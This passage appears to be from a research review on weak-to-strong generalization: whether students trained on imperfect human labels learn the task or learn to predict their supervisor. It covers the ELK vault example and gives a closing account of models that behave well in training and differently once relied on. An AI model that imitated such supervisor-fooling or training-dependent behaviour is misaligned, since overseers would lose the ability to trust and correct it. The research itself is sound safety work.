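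This beat simple majority voting, especially on the hard levels. The best result with a 34-billion-parameter model was 52.5% on a test covering all five levels, using 1,024 solutions per problem. Simple voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. In some cases, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems also beat ordinary training on problems of every level. Sun and colleagues argue that this is because checking a solution is easier than finding one. They assume high-quality supervision on the easy problems.

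A later comparison supports the idea that the training method matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on problems with fewer steps improved performance on problems with more steps for every method tested except plain fine-tuning. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, worked best.

#### Evidence that the transfer is limited

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They estimated how hard each question is for language models from the results of thousands of models. Their statistical model gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly as

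$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model of ability 1, for example, has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. Accuracy fell as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes below that of the model before fine-tuning.

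These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, the one method that failed to help in the 2026 comparison. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so training on a narrow set of new examples could teach them less and damage more of what they had learned. Hase and colleagues mostly used a model without such training and put the examples in its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

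The two papers also use "hard" in different senses. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly or not at all with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for the length of answers to competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on the competition problems.

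This mismatch could help or hurt human supervision. A question that people cannot judge may be no harder for the student than the questions they can judge, so labels on the questions they can judge could be enough. But some questions that people find easy are hard for models, so the questions people can label easily do not necessarily include those the student can learn easily.

Some inputs may connect the two kinds, such as a program with both an obvious crash and a subtle security flaw. A reviewer would reject it because of the crash, and a capable student might learn from many such rejections that the security flaw is bad too. Shin and colleagues require this kind of overlap. It would not help with flaws that occur only in programs that otherwise seem to work well, because reviewers would approve those programs.

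### When something else is easier to learn than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when hard cases contain a misleading pattern. They gave a language model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods for getting the model to pick the right solution lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

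One easy-to-hard method trained a linear classifier on the model's internal features to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most of the other methods used no correct labels in training, and the rest combined unsupervised methods with the labelled number comparisons. On a set of political statements, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even though the prompt was about accuracy.

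Easy examples did help with one task that resembles real oversight, separating malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the available training examples were safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier trained on number comparisons ranked a malicious command sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. It did so only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

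The methods also failed to identify questions without a definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements, the methods' confidence was about as high on the value judgements as on the maths. The student's confidence would therefore have been little help to a supervisor trying to find questions beyond the student's ability.

These tests did not include weak-to-strong training or full fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about a student that learns from human labels. Some of the datasets are also artificial. Researchers could see the failures only because they had the correct answers. Hase and colleagues likewise had to use questions that people had already labelled reliably, and caution that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. On such questions, labellers might agree with each other and with the student while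 all of them were wrong.

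## Will a far more capable student learn the task or learn to predict its supervisor?

A richer student class is more likely to contain the correct function, as the misfit theorem requires, but also the teacher's mistakes. In the three-feature example, the truth was (2, 0, 0), the teacher was (1.5, 0.5, 1), and the student had an error of 0.5 because it lacked feature 3. If the student gains that feature, it copies the teacher exactly, so the misfit falls from 1 to 0 and the student's error rises to the teacher's 1.5.

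The extra feature does help if the correct answer depends on it strongly enough. Here the teacher stays the same and only the true weight of feature 3 changes:

| True weight of feature 3 | Teacher's error | Student without feature 3 | Student with feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 0.54 |

With all three features, the student always exactly matches its teacher. Extra capacity can raise a poor student to the teacher's level, as in the last row, but no higher if training copies the labels as closely as possible. This leaves a gap in the theory, because in practice the larger student is usually the one that improves. Xu and colleagues object that misfit analyses often assume realizability without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

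If the student can represent everything its teacher can, any gain must come from how it trains. In the earlier example, where the truth is (2, 0, 0), the student's error is 0.51 if training ends when it has learned the teacher's full weights on features 1 and 2 but only a tenth of its weight on feature 3. If the student has instead learned the teacher's full weight on feature 3 and a tenth of its weights on the other two, its error is about 4.43. The student's error therefore depends on the order in which it learns the features, and pretraining strongly influences that order.

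The expansion theorems have a similar weakness, because they rely on the student giving paraphrases the same answer. In the earlier example, each of 20 groups of reviews had one wrong label and four right ones, so a student that treated paraphrases alike had to disagree with its teacher. A more capable student might identify which of the five paraphrases would mislead the teacher. It could then fit every label by learning to predict its teacher, answering that paraphrase wrongly and the other four correctly.

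### Reporting the truth or predicting a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for human supervisors. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. A plan that lets a thief tamper with the camera could produce a video that shows nothing wrong. To predict that video, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so it has information that the people watching lack.

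Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it by labelling videos. Two very different reporters could result:

- The direct translator looks up the answer in the AI's own model of what is happening and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

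The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever a person would be right. Suppose people label 1,000 videos, are fooled by 20 of them in a predictable way, and press the wrong key on another 30. The direct translator's answers differ from all 50 wrong labels, while the human simulator's differ from only the 30 slips, because it predicts the 20 mistakes. Training on these labels therefore favours the simulator, and more labels of the same kind would favour it more.

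One remedy is to train only on questions that people can answer with confidence. If the labels contain no mistakes, the simulator loses its advantage, but the direct translator doesn't gain one, because both reporters fit every label. They differ only on the hard questions, which the training data leave out, so something other than the labels has to favour the direct translator.

### Is telling the truth simpler?

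A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which answers truthfully, over the human simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only a way to find each human concept inside the AI's model.

Christiano and colleagues say the answer depends on the AI. The description needed to simulate a person stays the same length as the AI grows, but the description needed to translate the AI's knowledge into human concepts may get longer. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units of description and the questions involve ten concepts. If each concept takes 20 units to translate, answering truthfully takes 200 units, and a preference for shorter descriptions strongly favors it. If the AI represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, each concept might take 200 units, and answering truthfully would then take 2,000.

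Pretraining on human writing may also have covered most of the 1,000 units already. The model has learned a great deal about what people say and believe to predict their text, and the reporter could reuse that knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation. The direct translator can reuse the AI's work in figuring out what is happening, which the AI has already done to make its prediction, while the simulator must also reproduce a person's reasoning. This penalty fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation and the AI's model is very large, but they could not rule out that cleverly chosen training questions would make it work.

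Another idea is to look for inconsistency. A human simulator might report tampering in one video and deny it in a nearly identical one, because only the first contains a visible clue. People could notice this without knowing the answer in either case, much as they could notice a student that answers paraphrases of a question differently. But a reporter could learn to pass any consistency check people can apply. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to rewarding reporters for answers that vary with the AI's internal state. A reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

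These cases are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works however the AI reasons, so they rejected a method if they found one plausible way it could fail. They also thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. Their argument shows that a model with low training loss may have learned to predict its supervisor instead of learning the task, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in real training.

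### Do larger students copy more mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers, especially on questions the teacher got wrong. If capacity were all that mattered, larger students would have copied more of their teachers' mistakes. The trend appeared without early stopping, and it also held when they measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of counting answers.

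They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is fairly limited. This would help explain why larger students do better in practice, but it is an observation about training and doesn't follow from the misfit theorem.

The students still copied some of their teachers' errors. With plain training, a student's agreement with its teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size. The confidence term reduced this agreement, mainly on the teacher's mistakes. In a handful of cases, the student then matched the correct answers more often than it matched its teacher's labels.

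True accuracy rose and then fell during training when the gap between the models was large, but typically kept rising when the gap was small. Larger students may therefore copy fewer mistakes in a short run and still come to imitate their teachers more closely if training continues. Testing this would require varying both model size and the number of labels, because a trend measured at one training length may not hold at another.

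#### Later evidence

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also found that larger students generally agreed less with their teachers, but with plain training, agreement stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 at every size tested. A student's accuracy can exceed its teacher's by at most the share of questions on which they disagree, so at 0.87 agreement the gain is at most 13 percentage points.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained students on preference signals from weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But a 7-billion student taught by a 3-billion model also improved more than a 3-billion student taught by a 1.5-billion model, so a larger student could make better use of its teacher. Neither comparison measures how much the student copied its teacher. A weaker teacher may give worse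 labels, which would reduce the improvement even if the student were no more likely to copy them.

In a more directly relevant distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, extra teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, this happened even when a large capability gap remained, which suggests that more data can lead even a capable student to copy its teacher.

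Researchers who train recent models often take for granted the danger that a student will learn to predict its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites this as a reason not to imitate a weak model directly, and instead transfers the difference between a stronger and a weaker model to the student. The danger is a premise of the paper's design, but Feng and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell after direct imitation, which also suggests the danger is real.

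These later tests do not extend the range of the original experiment. A 7-billion-parameter student is less than five times the size of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, whereas the models in the 2023 experiment spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Widening the gap between two models would still not reproduce the ways human supervisors differ from model supervisors.

### Two ways in which the experiments may be too easy

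Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the future problem it represents. Both could make their results look better than they should.

They call one of these **imitation saliency**. A feature is salient if it is prominent in a model's representation, which makes it easy to elicit. Language models learn in pretraining to predict what people write, so a prediction of what a person would say is likely to be salient in them. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small fine-tuned model. That may have made them less likely to copy their teacher, and a student with a human supervisor would not have the same protection.

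Work on simulated school pupils gives some idea of what a far more capable student model might do. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) found that a model asked to play a struggling pupil tends to answer too well because it draws on its own competence. An explicit model of the pupil's behaviour counters this. To predict that a pupil will wrongly average two speeds, a model must know both how to compute average speed and where this pupil goes wrong, so a more competent model can imitate errors more accurately.

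This shows that a capable model can reproduce a weaker person's mistakes when its goal is to predict that person's answers. It doesn't show that ordinary training on human labels does the same, since a student in weak-to-strong training is supposed to learn the task and might do so. But both use the same kind of loss, which rewards matching the person's answer.

The other difference is **pretraining leakage**. The students had probably already read text that contained the answers or similar ones. Burns and colleagues consider it very likely that their models' pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ. Fine-tuning then only has to bring out something that people have already written down. A model whose abilities exceed ours may have learned them through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns in data, without seeing a person demonstrate them, and such knowledge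 may be harder to bring out.

Their prompting results fit this concern. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the relevant knowledge was already easy to elicit. The largest students also did at least as well with weak labels in the prompt as with plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

One experiment avoids most of the leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet's labels to teach image classification to models pretrained with DINO, which uses images without class labels. The students did significantly better than AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability that nobody demonstrated in pretraining. But the classes were ones that people can recognise, and the experiment didn't test imitation saliency, because the students had no experience of predicting AlexNet's mistakes.

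Burns and colleagues propose checking both differences with human teachers, for example by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models. Adults could then mark the results. This would test whether a student model that has read a great deal of writing by people like its supervisors learns the task or learns to predict the pupils. The correct answers would still be in its pretraining data, so a good result would not remove the worry about leakage.

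### The argument that truth is more salient

The main reply is that a capable student already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to identify it. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code, which should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor doesn't need to teach it this. If that concept is more salient to the student than human error, the student will learn to use it first.

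Several of the theorems assume conditions that favor learning the task. Wu and Sahai assume that the correct feature already stands out, and Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has identified the region where it lies. Experiments are needed to test whether these assumptions hold.

#### Evidence for it

One test is to see whether a model can find the truth without any labels. The self-labelling method that Wen and colleagues proposed in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

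$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\mathcal I(D).$$

𝒫(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. ℐ(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The score is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can easily apply.

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the labels found in this way worked as well as correct ones. The TruthfulQA result is especially relevant because its questions involve common misconceptions, so a model that gave the popular answer instead of the true one should do badly. On this test, the labels found with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did moderately worse than correct labels, while those found with a 70-billion-parameter one did roughly as well. That fits the idea that truth becomes more salient as models improve,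 though it is only one comparison.

However, pretraining leakage could account for the result. Whoever wrote the test had to know that these beliefs were misconceptions, and many people have corrected them in print, so the model's pretraining data may include the corrections. For a question that nobody has answered correctly, the data may contain only the misconception.

Making a task more salient can also improve weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues first trained reward models to predict the text of conversations in their preference data, without showing them which answers people preferred. Recovery then rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at peak true accuracy, which requires correct labels, recovery reached 30% to 40%. Some of the answers in the data came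 from people or stronger models, so the extra training on conversations may have leaked information too.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When the output was wrong, simple linear classifiers could usually still read the correct answer from the models' middle layers, so learning to make errors doesn't necessarily remove a model's internal representation of the correct answer.

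But these models had to answer correctly when Bob was absent, so training encouraged them to retain knowledge of the truth. Training with only one kind of supervisor doesn't provide that incentive. The models also reproduced the errors they had learned, so a model that knows the truth won't necessarily answer truthfully.

#### Evidence against it

Salience helps only if truth is the most salient feature that fits the task, and Canavan and colleagues showed that it sometimes isn't. In their maths test, a note about a character's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy. The test is a simple version of the problem with human supervisors, since the note gives the model somebody's belief alongside the truth. In comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about another feature, such as sexual explicitness.

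Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, in the hope that at least one predicted the truth, and using easy labelled examples to rule out irrelevant features. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

The scoring rule used by Wen and colleagues has the same limitation. It favours whichever rule is most coherent according to the model, whether that rule is "what is true" or "what people believe". A set of popular misconceptions can be free of contradictions and easy to predict, especially for a model trained on text that repeats them often.

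#### How long an advantage can last

In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, pretraining makes the student favour the truth at first, but predictable mistakes in the labels can outweigh that preference. Suppose the student is choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator, and each hypothesis allows a 5% chance that a label differs from its answer. Each time people are fooled in a predictable way, their label multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Twenty such labels multiply the odds by about 4 × 10²⁵. The student ends up preferring the direct translator only if its initial odds in favour of the translator were greater than that.

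If people are fooled on 2% of questions, 1,000 labels contain 20 such mistakes and 10,000 contain 200. Each mistake is evidence for predicting the supervisor over predicting the truth. The student therefore needs a larger initial advantage for the truth as labels accumulate, but the advantage from pretraining is fixed. Random slips don't have this effect, because neither the truth nor the supervisor's beliefs predict them.

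Neural networks don't update exactly like this, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that the argument from salience is stronger when the student trains on a modest number of labels, or on labels with very few predictable mistakes, than when it trains for a long time on everything people can be persuaded to label.

### Students that answer strategically

A human simulator is still an ordinary result of minimising a loss, because it fits its labels well. Christiano and colleagues also mention the more troubling possibility that a model behaves well during training because this serves some other goal, then behaves differently once people rely on it. Such a model could have the same training loss as an honest student.

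The theorems do not cover such a student. They describe functions that training selects for their fit to weak labels, sometimes with a penalty or early stopping, and they measure error on a fixed population of inputs. A student that answers differently depending on whether it is in training could satisfy every condition on the training population and still fail outside it.
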